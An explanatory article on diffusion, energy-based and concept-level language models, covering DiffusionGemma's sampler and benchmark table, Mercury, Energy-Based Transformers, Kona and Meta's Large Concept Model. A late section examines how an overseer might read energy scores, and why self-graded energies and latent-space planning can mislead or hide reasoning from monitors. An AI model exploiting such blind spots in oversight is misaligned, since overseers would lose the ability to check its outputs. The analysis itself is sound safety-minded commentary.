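DiffusionGemma reads the prompt with ordinary left-to-right attention and stores the results in the KV cache. It then fills the canvas with random tokens. In each denoising step, every canvas position can attend to the cache and the rest of the canvas.

The sampler draws a token for every position but accepts only some of them. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a single token has all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts tokens until the entropies of the accepted positions total more than 0.1. It replaces the rest with random tokens.

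The limit of 0.1 reduces the errors from filling several positions independently. The dependence the sampler ignores among the accepted tokens is at most the sum of their entropies, excluding the largest. In the earlier example, where a sentence ends in "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, each word has an entropy of one bit. This is far above the limit, so after accepting "New", the sampler will not accept a second word in the same step.

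The canvas alone would lose the words that the model had considered for the rejected positions. Self-conditioning preserves them. For each position, the program averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. A small feedforward network (FFW) then turns this average into a vector for the next step:

z = FFW( Σ p(v) · e(v) )

where e(v) is the embedding of token v. In the example, the last position might now hold a random token such as "copper", but the average behind its vector would lie halfway between "York" and "Angeles". Dieleman writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that self-conditioning greatly improves diffusion models that work on embeddings, although it is still unclear exactly why it helps so much with language and so much less with images and sound. The vectors carry information that is not in the visible draft, and Engels,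 McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, investigate how much of it people can read.

Each step draws new tokens for every position and ranks them again, so the sampler can reject a token that it accepted earlier. Google's developer guide calls this self-correction. In one of the developers' demonstrations, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma had to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the working. Gemma 4 answered −1, then got −25 in its working and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma's first guess was also −1, but it changed this to −15 and then to −25 as it filled in the working on the same canvas.

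The sampler allows up to 48 steps. It stops early if the average entropy has fallen to 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step. This usually happens after about 12 steps, with averages ranging from 9 on GSM8K to 17 on Codeforces programming contests. The rule measures the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. When the earlier version of the model fell into a loop, its entropy collapsed and the sampler stopped as if the text were finished.

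The developers also use early stopping to argue that diffusion adapts to the structure of a task. DiffusionGemma needed 4 steps to produce a string of binary digits when each digit depended only on digits in the prompt, and 7 when each depended on the two digits before it in the output. An autoregressive model would need far more than 7 steps to produce the 40 tokens (20 digits and the spaces between them). But the second string repeats 0, 1, 1, so the model may have recognised the pattern instead of calculating each digit from the previous two.

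When a canvas is finished, the program runs it through the network once more with left-to-right attention, adds the results to the cache and starts on the next canvas. It doesn't have to recalculate earlier text, so it can write long responses efficiently. But it can't revise a finished canvas, so any error left in it stays in the context for everything that follows.

### Speed and quality together

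The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, both with written reasoning switched on. The second column of scores is for DiffusionGemma's weights when used to generate text from left to right. The loss is the difference between Gemma 4's score and DiffusionGemma's score using diffusion. The last column gives the speed of diffusion on one H100, where the developers report it.

| Benchmark | Diffusion | Left to right | Gemma 4 | Loss | Tokens per second |
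|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 19.2 | 1,365 |
| Putnam (university mathematics) | 67.4 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 13.6 | 1,331 |
| HiddenMath (Google's internal test) | 80.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 6.6 | 1,591 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 0.4 | 1,866 |
| MGSM (the same in several languages) | 84.8 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 1,527 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 9.1 | 1,208 |
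| BigBench EH (difficult reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 17.2 | 1,390 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 5.0 | – |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 81.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 4.8 | – |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 19.5 | 1,351 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 8.0 | 1,278 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 4.3 | 1,838 |
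| BigCodeBench (programming) | 46.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 4.2 | 1,560 |
| LBPP (programming) | 81.0 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 8.5 | 1,510 |
| Natural2Code (Google's internal test) | 94.0 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 2.3 | 1,683 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1,429 | 1,569 | 1,718 | 289 | 951 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 1,368 |
| Tau2 Retail (agent tasks) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 14.0 | – |
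| Tau2 Airline (agent tasks) | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 7.0 | – |
| Tau2 Telecom (agent tasks) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 14.9 | – |

The average loss is 8.8 points, excluding the Codeforces rating. With the same weights, the model loses 4.3 points when it generates text from left to right, so on average retraining accounts for about half of the loss and diffusion for the rest. The losses tend to be largest on hard reasoning and agent tasks. The MMMU-Pro result exaggerates the gap because the model sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning when a prompt contains images. With reasoning switched off, it scores 66.0, which is 6.5 points behind Gemma 4 in the same mode.

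Giving the released model more steps would probably recover little of the lost quality, since quality barely improves beyond 48 steps. The developers attribute the loss to the short conversion, training the model to generate in few steps, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4 that may not suit diffusion. They also acknowledge that by giving shorter answers, the model loses some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

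Those shorter answers also save time. On the seven benchmarks the developers used to measure speed, DiffusionGemma takes an average of about 2.9 seconds per answer. Gemma 4 writes nearly twice as many tokens at 303 per second, which takes about 24 seconds. Users could turn off Gemma 4's written reasoning, which would cut its time to about 6 seconds. That is still about twice as long as DiffusionGemma takes, but Gemma 4's answers are slightly better in this mode, averaging 83.9 on the seven benchmarks compared with 80.8 for DiffusionGemma with reasoning.

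Parallel drafting does not guarantee high speed. In the developers' tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, with 14 billion parameters, produced 1.8 tokens per pass and only 49 tokens per second on an H100. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, with 100 billion parameters, produced 4.6 tokens per pass and 375 tokens per second on eight newer B200 processors. Both ran at higher numerical precision than DiffusionGemma, but the developers estimate that this accounts for at most a factor of two in speed.

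Google's launch announcement in June gave lower speeds than the August technical report. There, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag promised more than 1,000 tokens per second on an H100, more than 700 on an RTX 5090 (a consumer graphics card) and a speed-up of "up to 4x". Google has not explained the difference, but the figures need not conflict. The later figure is an average, while "more than 1,000" is a minimum that the model meets on every reasoning-mode test in the table except Codeforces. The developers may also have improved the software in between. Willison (2026), in *Simon Willison's Weblog*, timed the model on NVIDIA's public service at launch and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second, including network delays and prompt processing.

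### Gemini Diffusion and Mercury

DiffusionGemma grew out of Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that Google previewed in May 2025. Willison recorded 857 tokens per second when he tried it. Google did not release the model's weights or make further announcements, so little else about it is publicly known.

Inception was already selling diffusion models. *Text Generation by Diffusion* describes its first, Mercury Coder, which wrote code and came in "small" and "mini" versions. Mercury 2 followed on February 24, 2026, and added written reasoning. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Stefano Ermon, Inception's chief executive, claims 1,009 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors and quality competitive with the leading models built for speed. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, the company also reported that Mercury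 2 completed a response in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning.

Independent measurements of its speed vary widely. In July 2026 DiffusionGemma's developers sent benchmark questions to Mercury 2 through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. Inception does not publish how long each part of a response takes, so they fitted the total time to the equation

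time = α · (input tokens) + β · (output tokens) + γ

where γ covers network delays and other fixed costs. The speed of generation is then 1/β. They estimated 600 tokens per second at high reasoning effort and 547 at medium effort. These estimates are slightly generous to Mercury 2, because it sometimes got stuck in a loop and produced 50,000 tokens very quickly without answering.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measured a median of about 987 tokens per second for Mercury 2 that same month, close to Inception's claim. Later versions of its *Inception* page list lower speeds, 794 in one and 455 in another. The result can depend on the choice of questions, and also on hardware and traffic, which a customer can't control. A user may also have to wait for the model to finish reasoning. Artificial Analysis measured 4 to 6 seconds before the first token of Mercury 2's answer.

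The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* claims that DiffusionGemma is about 2.5 times as fast as Mercury 2. The comparison is uneven, since DiffusionGemma ran on a dedicated H100 and Mercury 2 ran on a public service with unknown hardware. Mercury 2 at high effort scored better on 13 of the 16 benchmarks reported for both models, including 91.7 against 69.1 on AIME 2026. Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, so these scores are weak evidence about which company's method is better. Still, they show that a diffusion model can beat Gemma 4, the model DiffusionGemma was adapted from, on a hard mathematics test.

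Inception has released two more models since. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Ermon claims that Mercury 2.5 generates 1,107 tokens per second and has a "40% increase in intelligence" over Mercury 2, and believes it was the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained at the time. Artificial Analysis measured 746 and 728 tokens per second, and its intelligence index does not show a 40% gain. In one copy of the index, Mercury 2.5 scores 12 and Mercury 2 scores 11, while in the other, Mercury 2.5 is two points behind. Ermon does not say which measure his 40% figure is based on.

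Mercury 3 followed in October 2026. Inception says it is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury but just as fast, and that it accepts a million tokens of context, compared with 260,000 for Mercury 2.5. A larger model normally has more weights to fetch, so matching the old speed would require faster hardware, fewer denoising steps or a design that uses only some of its weights at a time. Inception charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, before a launch discount. These prices suggest Inception considers diffusion viable in the cloud, despite Google's warning about busy servers, although we can't tell from them what the service costs to run.

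### Continuous diffusion

DiffusionGemma combines a draft made of tokens with vectors from the previous step. In continuous diffusion, the draft itself consists of vectors throughout. The program replaces each token with its embedding e and mixes in random noise ε, for example as

xₜ = (1 − t) · e + t · ε

and the network learns to recover the original. To write, it starts from pure noise, removes it over several steps and converts the vectors into tokens at the end, often by choosing the nearest embedding.

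This is harder with text than with images. Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any token, so a draft can drift into an empty region and end up as unrelated words. If the network learns the embeddings at the same time as the denoising, it can make them all identical, which makes every prediction easy and useless. The model also learns only from a narrow range of noise levels, because a little noise leaves every token recognisable and a lot destroys them all. In 2022, Dieleman and his colleagues addressed this with a method that measures the model's uncertainty during training and concentrates on the noise levels where that uncertainty changes fastest.

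Several groups returned to continuous diffusion in 2026, and Dieleman thinks the main reason is that continuous models are easier to compress into a few steps. A discrete sampler that fills all positions in a single step can't rule out mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles". In a continuous model, all the randomness is in the initial noise, which is available at every position. The model can learn to turn half of the possible noise vectors into "New York" and the other half into "Los Angeles", so that it produces a matching pair in a single step.

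A technique called flow maps makes use of this. An ordinary diffusion model predicts the direction of a small step from noise towards text, and a program follows these predictions one at a time. A flow map learns to predict where the whole path ends, so it can get there in one step or a few. Early in 2026, three groups adapted flow maps to language. Using fewer steps makes writing faster and makes it easier to train a model with rewards. But it is still hard for a network of limited size to capture all the dependencies in a text in one step.

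Discrete models can also learn to use fewer steps, as DiffusionGemma does, averaging 12. Other researchers have tried to combine discrete and continuous diffusion. CANDI, from 2025, masks some tokens and adds continuous noise only at those positions, so the model always has some intact words to learn from.

The titles of two of the 2026 papers, on RePlaid and LangFlow, claim that continuous diffusion now matches discrete diffusion. Dieleman, who helped develop two of the early continuous methods, agrees that the consensus in favour of discrete diffusion is weakening, but he considers evaluation a weak point of the whole field. Many diffusion models cannot easily compute the probability of a text, so researchers often use an autoregressive model to score their output instead. The score then depends partly on the strengths and weaknesses of that model, and Franca and Tong have shown that it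 is easy to game. Results on tasks with checkable answers, like those in the table for DiffusionGemma, would be more convincing evidence that continuous models have caught up.

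## Energy-Based Transformers: predicting by lowering a score

Energy-Based Transformers (2025) are the best-known attempt to build a language model that searches for a low-energy answer. Like continuous diffusion models, they start from random noise and refine a vector in steps, but each step follows the slope of the energy downward.

### Energy and the normaliser

The energy E(x, y) is low when a candidate y fits an input x. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the standard way to turn energies into probabilities:

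p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)) over every candidate y′. For three candidates with energies of 0, 1 and 3, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, which add up to 1.42. Dividing each by 1.42 gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three energies would leave the probabilities unchanged, because Z would shrink by the same factor as each exponential.

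Z is impossible to compute when the candidates are whole texts. For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has 50,000¹⁰²⁴ terms, or roughly 10⁴⁸¹². An autoregressive model avoids this sum by normalising one token at a time, which takes 1,024 sums of 50,000 terms each. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in instalments.

Training needs Z because a text's probability depends on the energies of all the other texts. A program that only lowered the energy of real text could give every text the same low energy and learn nothing. Researchers can estimate the effect of Z by drawing samples from the model, but this is slow. The most efficient samplers follow the slope of the energy, but *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) points out that they don't work on discrete inputs such as text. They can't move gradually from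 "cat" to "dog" because there are no points in between.

Researchers keep using energies partly because they are easy to combine. Dai and Du show that adding two models' energies, without retraining either model, favours candidates that satisfy both models' requirements. However, the energies have to be scaled correctly. If one energy is (y − 3)² and the other is (y − 1)², their sum is lowest at y = 2, which satisfies neither requirement. The sum acts as a logical "and" only if some candidate satisfies both requirements, or if one penalty is steep enough to override the other.

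### Predicting the next token by gradient descent

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, avoid both problems by changing what counts as a candidate. Their language model still writes one token at a time from left to right. For each token, the candidate y is an entire probability distribution over the vocabulary, stored as a vector. A vector can change by small amounts, so the energy has a slope. The transformer reads the text so far together with the candidate and outputs a single number, the energy. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly moves the candidate downhill:

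y ← y − α ∇E(x, y)

Here ∇E is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose y is a single number and E = (y − 3)², which is lowest at y = 3 and has a slope of 2(y − 3). Start at y = 0 with α = 0.25. The slope is −6, so the first step moves y to 1.5. The slope there is −3, so the second step moves y to 2.25, and the third moves it to 2.625. Each step halves the remaining distance to 3, and the energy falls from 9 to 2.25, 0.56 and 0.14.

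Whether y settles at 3 depends on the step size α. With α = 0.5, y reaches 3 in one step. With α = 1, it alternates between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger α it moves further from 3 at each step. A real energy function has thousands of dimensions, some much steeper than others, so a step size that works in one direction can be far too large in another.

Training runs a few of these steps and compares the final distribution with the true next token, using the same loss as an ordinary language model, then adjusts the network's parameters so that the descent would have ended closer to the true token. This never requires computing Z. It also avoids the older contrastive approach, which lowers the energy of correct candidates and raises that of wrong ones. Gladstone and colleagues consider that approach hard to scale because the number of wrong candidates grows exponentially with the number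 of dimensions.

Training takes more computation because it has to differentiate through the descent. Each descent step uses a derivative of the energy, so computing how the result depends on the parameters requires second derivatives. An efficient method keeps this computation proportional to the size of the model, as in ordinary training, but every step adds to it.

Training on the endpoint can also put the minimum in the wrong place. Suppose the network can learn the position of the minimum, θ, in E = (y − θ)². Three steps from 0 with α = 0.25 bring y to 0.875θ. If the right answer is 3 and training always takes three steps, θ will settle at 3.43, because the third step then lands exactly on 3. A fourth step would overshoot to 3.21. Gladstone and colleagues therefore vary the number and size of the steps at random during training. They also add noise to each step, so the model learns more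 of the energy landscape, and store earlier candidates to simulate longer descents.

### Extra steps and several candidates

An ordinary transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard it is to predict. An Energy-Based Transformer can take more steps on a hard token and stop once the energy stops changing. It can also start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues call both methods "System 2 Thinking", after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thought.

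The second method depends on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The paper's example is a maze, where confirming that a path leads to the exit takes much less work than finding the path. The analogy is weaker for ordinary text, because a path can be checked against the maze's walls, but nothing in a half-finished sentence determines whether "river" should have a probability of 0.2 or 0.3.

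The table shows how much each method reduced perplexity on a bracket-matching test, and what happened when the researchers left out one of their training techniques.

| Training | More steps | More steps and several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Without added noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
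| Without stored candidates | 14.8% | 17.8% |

When the model was trained with a fixed number of steps, extra steps did not improve its predictions, which is consistent with the misplaced minimum in the toy case. Random step sizes were essential. The other two techniques helped only slightly when the program could choose among several candidates, and made results worse when it could not.

### The claims of 35% and 29%

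Gladstone and colleagues trained their language models from scratch on a 100-billion-token sample of web text and compared them with Transformer++, an improved version of the standard transformer. They varied the amount of data, batch size, depth, width, number of parameters and total computation. As each of these increased, Energy-Based Transformers improved faster than Transformer++, by "up to 35%" according to the abstract.

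That figure compares rates of improvement, so it does not mean the models were 35% better. In one comparison with identical training setups, the Energy-Based Transformer had the worse perplexity on its training corpus, 33.43 against 31.36. It improved more than 30% faster as data and batch size grew, but only slightly faster as parameters and computation grew. The results are therefore more promising for developers short of text than for those short of computing power.

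The largest models tested had 800 million parameters. Gladstone and colleagues expect the advantage to hold for models a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times as much data. Energy-Based Transformers would then overtake ordinary ones by a wide margin, but this depends on the trends continuing unchanged far beyond the range they tested.

The same matched pair gives some evidence that the Energy-Based Transformer generalises better. Despite its worse score on the training corpus, it had lower perplexity on three of four other datasets: 43.3 against 49.6 on GSM8K, 72.6 against 79.8 on elementary mathematics questions, and 125.3 against 131.5 on matching brackets. It was slightly worse on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test (53.1 against 52.3). These numbers measure how well the models predict the text of the tests. With perplexities this high, both models would probably solve few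 of the problems.

The other headline figure is that extra computation improved the model's performance on language by 29% more than it improved the baseline's. The 29% is the largest reduction in perplexity from extra steps and candidates on data unlike the training text. The baseline's improvement was necessarily zero, because running an ordinary transformer again on the same input gives the same output. Transformers usually benefit from extra computation by writing out their reasoning, but the models in this experiment were too small for that to help. The result shows that the descent improves predictions, but not that it works better than a written chain of thought or than spending the same computation on a larger transformer.

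The benefit of choosing among five candidates grew during training, from 4–8% to 10–14%, and extra computation helped more on data that differed more from the training text. Gladstone and colleagues also report problems. Poorly chosen step sizes or numbers of steps often made training unstable, and both training and use took more computation than for an ordinary transformer. The models also struggled with data that has many distinct good answers, such as images of a given class, probably because training favours an energy landscape with a single minimum. Next-token prediction partly avoids this problem, since one distribution can give both "New" and "Los" a probability of a half. A model that searched for a whole sentence as one vector could not avoid the problem this way.

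### Successors in 2026

No independent group appears to have replicated the language results. Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) released the closest successor, *OpenEBFM*, in October with its weights and training code. OpenEBFM refines a hidden vector z by lowering E(x, z), whereas an Energy-Based Transformer refines a guess at the next token. The energy in OpenEBFM therefore scores an internal state rather than a possible answer. A second output of the same transformer then uses the refined vector to predict the token in the usual way.

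The models have between 268 million and 1.03 billion parameters. Pu and colleagues compared them with GPT-style transformers on 19 question-answering tasks. After training on the web corpus DCLM, the largest energy-based model averaged 44.7% and the corresponding GPT 39.8%. The smallest models averaged 36.9% and 36.1%, respectively, and when trained on another corpus, FineWeb, the smallest GPT was slightly ahead. The energy-based models' lead on DCLM widened with size, as Gladstone and colleagues had predicted.

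However, these comparisons give both models the same number of training tokens, not the same amount of computation. The energy-based model runs the network forwards and backwards to refine z, then forwards again to predict the token. Pu and colleagues plot results at equal computation only for energy-based models of different sizes. They also used only one gradient step, so the model does little search in the usual sense. The gain might come from the extra pass through the network, whether or not that pass is used to lower an energy. A GPT with an equivalent extra pass would be a fairer baseline.

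Second derivatives are also a practical obstacle. Developers normally split a large model across many processors, but according to Pu and colleagues, the standard software for this does not yet handle second derivatives efficiently. Each processor therefore had to hold the entire model, which limited the model's size to what fits on one NVIDIA H200. Better software could remove this limit, but until it does, it is hard to test whether the advantage holds at the scale of leading models.

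*NRGPT* (2026) modifies a GPT so that its layers move tokens across an energy landscape. This movement is true gradient descent under some conditions, but those conditions do not necessarily produce the best models. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) reports stable training without the special components that earlier energy-based models needed, though only for images. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) fine-tune an ordinary language model so that the texts it generates match real ones in their overall features. They report the same accuracy as reinforcement learning, without a reward or a program to check the answers.

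### Scoring whole drafts in diffusion models

Energies can also repair the main weakness of parallel diffusion, which draws several tokens in one step as if they were independent. Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, keep a trained diffusion model and multiply its probability for a complete draft by a correction:

p(x₀ | xₜ) = p_diff(x₀ | xₜ) · exp(−E(x₀, xₜ)) / Z(xₜ)

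Here xₜ is the partly masked text, x₀ is a completed draft, and p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution. The energy is computed over the whole draft, so it can penalise combinations of words that don't belong together. Researchers call this a residual model because the energy only has to learn what the base model gets wrong. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) describes the same idea for autoregressive models. A separate classifier could easily distinguish those models' output from human writing.

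One way to get the energy is to borrow an existing autoregressive model, which can score a finished draft in a single pass. The energy is then

E = −log p_AR(x₀) + log p_diff(x₀ | xₜ)

In the earlier example, the diffusion model gives "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" a probability of 1/4 each. A good autoregressive model gives the first two 1/2 each and the others zero. The correction exp(−E) is the autoregressive model's probability divided by the diffusion model's, so it is 2 for the real cities and 0 for the other two. Multiplying the diffusion model's 1/4 by this correction gives the correct probabilities of 1/2 and 0.

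The sampler can't compute Z, so it draws several drafts from the diffusion model and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its correction. This works only if at least one draft is good. With two drafts, there is a 1/4 chance that both contain an impossible city. If a step fills in ten such pairs, only about one draft in a thousand gets all of them right, so a handful of drafts will rarely include one. The energy therefore makes it safer to fill in a few more tokens per step, but it does not make one-step generation reliable.

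Xu and colleagues report that their method generates text up to 1.3 times as fast at equal quality. With the same number of steps, they report an improvement of up to 49% in generative perplexity, a measure in which an autoregressive model scores the output. This measure probably overstates the gain when the method uses another autoregressive model to pick its drafts. They also trained an energy function that doesn't rely on an autoregressive model, by fine-tuning a bidirectional transformer to distinguish real text from the diffusion model's drafts.

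### Autoregressive models as energy-based models

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that autoregressive and energy-based models can represent the same distributions. This challenges a common argument for energy-based models, that they judge a text as a whole while an autoregressive model can't look ahead.

The proof builds on the chain rule. Suppose there are only four possible texts, AC, AD, BC and BD, and their values of exp(−E) are 6, 2, 1 and 1. These add up to Z = 10, so AC has a probability of 0.6. An autoregressive model can produce the same result if it chooses A first with a probability of (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8 and then C with a probability of 6/8 = 0.75. The first choice already takes account of everything that could follow A. In general, the autoregressive score for a token must be

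q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where s is the text so far, r is the token's own contribution to the negative energy, and V is the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations. In the example, if the energy assigns no score until the text is complete, the scores for A and B are log 8 and log 2.

Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes little computation, because V at each point requires only a sum over possible next tokens. The opposite conversion requires a sum over all continuations, which is as hard as computing Z. But ordinary training never has to compute that sum explicitly, and an autoregressive model that perfectly fits the distribution of its training text has already learned V. Blondel and colleagues tested this on artificial languages small enough for Z to be computed exactly, and the two kinds of transformer reached the same loss at nearly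 the same pace.

The equivalence holds for functions that can take any value, not for networks of limited size. An autoregressive network must estimate the value of every possible future from the preceding text alone, while an energy-based network can score the finished text. Blondel and colleagues also show that the divergence between the two distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in any token's score, where T is the maximum length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. The theorem therefore counters the claim that next-token prediction rules out planning, but it does not show which kind of network learns to plan more easily.

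The argument about whole texts does not favour Energy-Based Transformers in particular, either. Their language version scores one next-token distribution at a time, so it has to learn to predict later text from earlier text, as an ordinary transformer does.

The same paper makes a connection to reinforcement learning. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward R while staying close to a reference model, p_ref. The ideal result has the form

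p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y))

which is an energy-based model whose energy is −R − log p_ref. If the reference model finds two replies equally likely and the reward for one is higher by 2, the ideal model prefers it by a factor of about 7.4. Reinforcement learning trains an autoregressive model to imitate this distribution, so many ordinary chat models already approximate an energy-based one.

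### Kona

The San Francisco company Logical Intelligence announced an energy-based reasoning model called Kona 1.0 in January 2026. The company said partners in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors would begin pilots that quarter. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and longtime advocate of energy-based models, joined its leadership. In a copy of the announcement on SpaceDaily, chief executive Eve Bodnia claims to see "the first credible signs of AGI" in Kona.

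According to Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning*, Kona produces a complete reasoning trace at once instead of step by step. The company says the energy can also score an unfinished trace and identify the step that introduced a contradiction. If the score is accurate, that would be more useful than a score for only the final answer.

The public evidence for Kona comes from Sudoku. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) compares Kona with large language models and claims sharp advantages on problems that need verifiably correct solutions. Sudoku suits this kind of model unusually well because its rules are complete and exact, and each violation is easy to score. Conventional software has also long solved such puzzles without any learning. Success at Sudoku is therefore weak evidence of ability on tasks whose constraints nobody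 has written down. No independent test of Kona appears to have been published.

The company also says Kona "replaces trust with proof". The energy can prove that an answer follows the rules only if it encodes them exactly and zero means none are broken. If a network has learned the energy from examples, a low value is an estimate and can be wrong. Another version of the Logical Intelligence website says Kona plans in latent space instead of text tokens, which would leave an overseer with less to read and more reason to rely on the score.

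### What an energy value tells an overseer

An overseer might hope to use the energy as a warning sign. In the examples that Gladstone and colleagues give, the energy tracks how hard a word is to predict. Predictable words such as "the" and "but" quickly reach low energies, while the energies of "fox" and "problem" stay high. A system could pause or ask for help when the energy does not fall.

Training does not guarantee this, however. The loss depends only on where the descent ends, and the descent depends only on the slope of the energy. Adding 10 to the energy of every candidate in one context, but not in others, would leave every prediction unchanged. Training therefore does not ensure that energies are comparable between contexts, and a threshold such as "stop above 5" would rely on a pattern that training does not enforce. Comparing candidates for the same context is safer, because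 a shared constant cancels out.

Ordinary language models provide a similar signal, with similar limits. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) computes an energy from the scores an autoregressive model gives to all possible next tokens. As a 3-billion-parameter model learned the puzzle game Sokoban, the energy of the tokens specifying its moves correlated at 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between attempts. For its reasoning or its whole response, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise, so an overseer who averaged the energy over everything the model wrote would have missed the signal.

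Even a well-calibrated energy would measure how well text fits the training data, not whether it is true or safe. If people often write that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, a model that predicts text well should give that claim a low energy in a suitable context. It should also give a low energy to a dangerous instruction in the kind of document where such instructions are common. A true but surprising statement, meanwhile, can get a high energy.

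The energy is not an independent check either, because the same network produces the answer and grades it. Gladstone and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a generator guided by a separate verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. They found that their combined model became more robust to its own errors as training went on. But if the network gives a false answer a low energy, the descent will lead towards that answer, the final score will indicate that it is right, and extra steps will make the mistake look more certain.

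An energy can reflect safety if developers train it on safety judgements, as they do with some reward models, or add a separate safety term, as LeCun proposes with built-in costs. Pu and colleagues suggest scoring whole blocks of text this way, so that a constraint could apply to a complete sentence before the model outputs its first word, but they leave this to future work.

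## The Large Concept Model: predicting sentences instead of words

An Energy-Based Transformer searches for its prediction, which is still a distribution over the next token. Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), released in December 2024, instead predicts a vector for the whole next sentence. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) start from how people plan what they say. A researcher who gives the same talk several times may use different words each time, or even another language, but keeps the ideas in the same order. Barrault and colleagues call such an idea a concept, and for a first test they treat each sentence as one concept.

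### From sentences to vectors and back

To continue a text, the program splits it into sentences and cuts up any that are longer than 200 characters. SONAR's encoder converts each sentence into a fixed-size vector. A transformer reads these vectors in order and predicts the next one, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into words. The program then adds the predicted vector to the sequence and repeats the process. Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text.", so the program stops when it predicts a vector close to the one for that sentence.

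This training changes only the transformer in the middle. SONAR already existed as a translation system. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) explains that SONAR's encoder averages its outputs for all the tokens in a sentence into one vector. The decoder has to reproduce or translate the sentence from that vector alone. Sentences that mean the same thing in different languages therefore get similar vectors. SONAR covers text in 200 languages and speech in 76, so a transformer trained on English vectors can summarise a Vietnamese article in Vietnamese.

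Working with sentences also shortens the sequence. At 10 to 20 tokens per sentence, a text of 2,000 tokens becomes 100 to 200 vectors, and attention compares 100 to 400 times fewer pairs. Encoding and decoding require extra computation, but Barrault and colleagues calculate that the LCM still needs less computation than a token-level model unless sentences are shorter than about 10 tokens.

### The averaging problem

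The simplest way to predict a vector is regression, which trains the network to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the true next vector. This fails when a text could continue in several ways. Suppose a sentence vector is a single number and the next sentence is equally likely to lie at +1 or −1. The average squared error of a guess g is

½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1

which is lowest at g = 0. A guess of +1 would be exactly right half the time, but its average error is 2, while the guess of 0 is never right and has an average error of 1. A softmax over tokens can split the probability instead.

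Barrault and colleagues tested regression in a version called Base-LCM and compared it with two kinds of alternative. The first is continuous diffusion, with sentence vectors in place of token embeddings. The noisy version of a vector x is

xₜ = αₜ x + σₜ ε, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

where ε is random noise, and the network uses the preceding sentences to help it recover x. It still minimises squared error, so it still averages, but only over the sentences that fit the noisy draft. In the example above, suppose the draft is at 0.7 and signal and noise are equally strong (αₜ² = σₜ² = 0.5). The answer +1 is then about seven times as likely as −1, and the best guess is 0.76. By the time noise makes up only a tenth of the variance, a draft at 0.7 leaves practically no doubt, and the best guess is almost exactly 1. The starting noise therefore decides between the two answers, as it did between "New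 York" and "Los Angeles".

The One-Tower version uses a single transformer to read the earlier sentences and remove the noise. The Two-Tower version uses a separate network for each task. Both write one sentence at a time, with 40 denoising steps per sentence.

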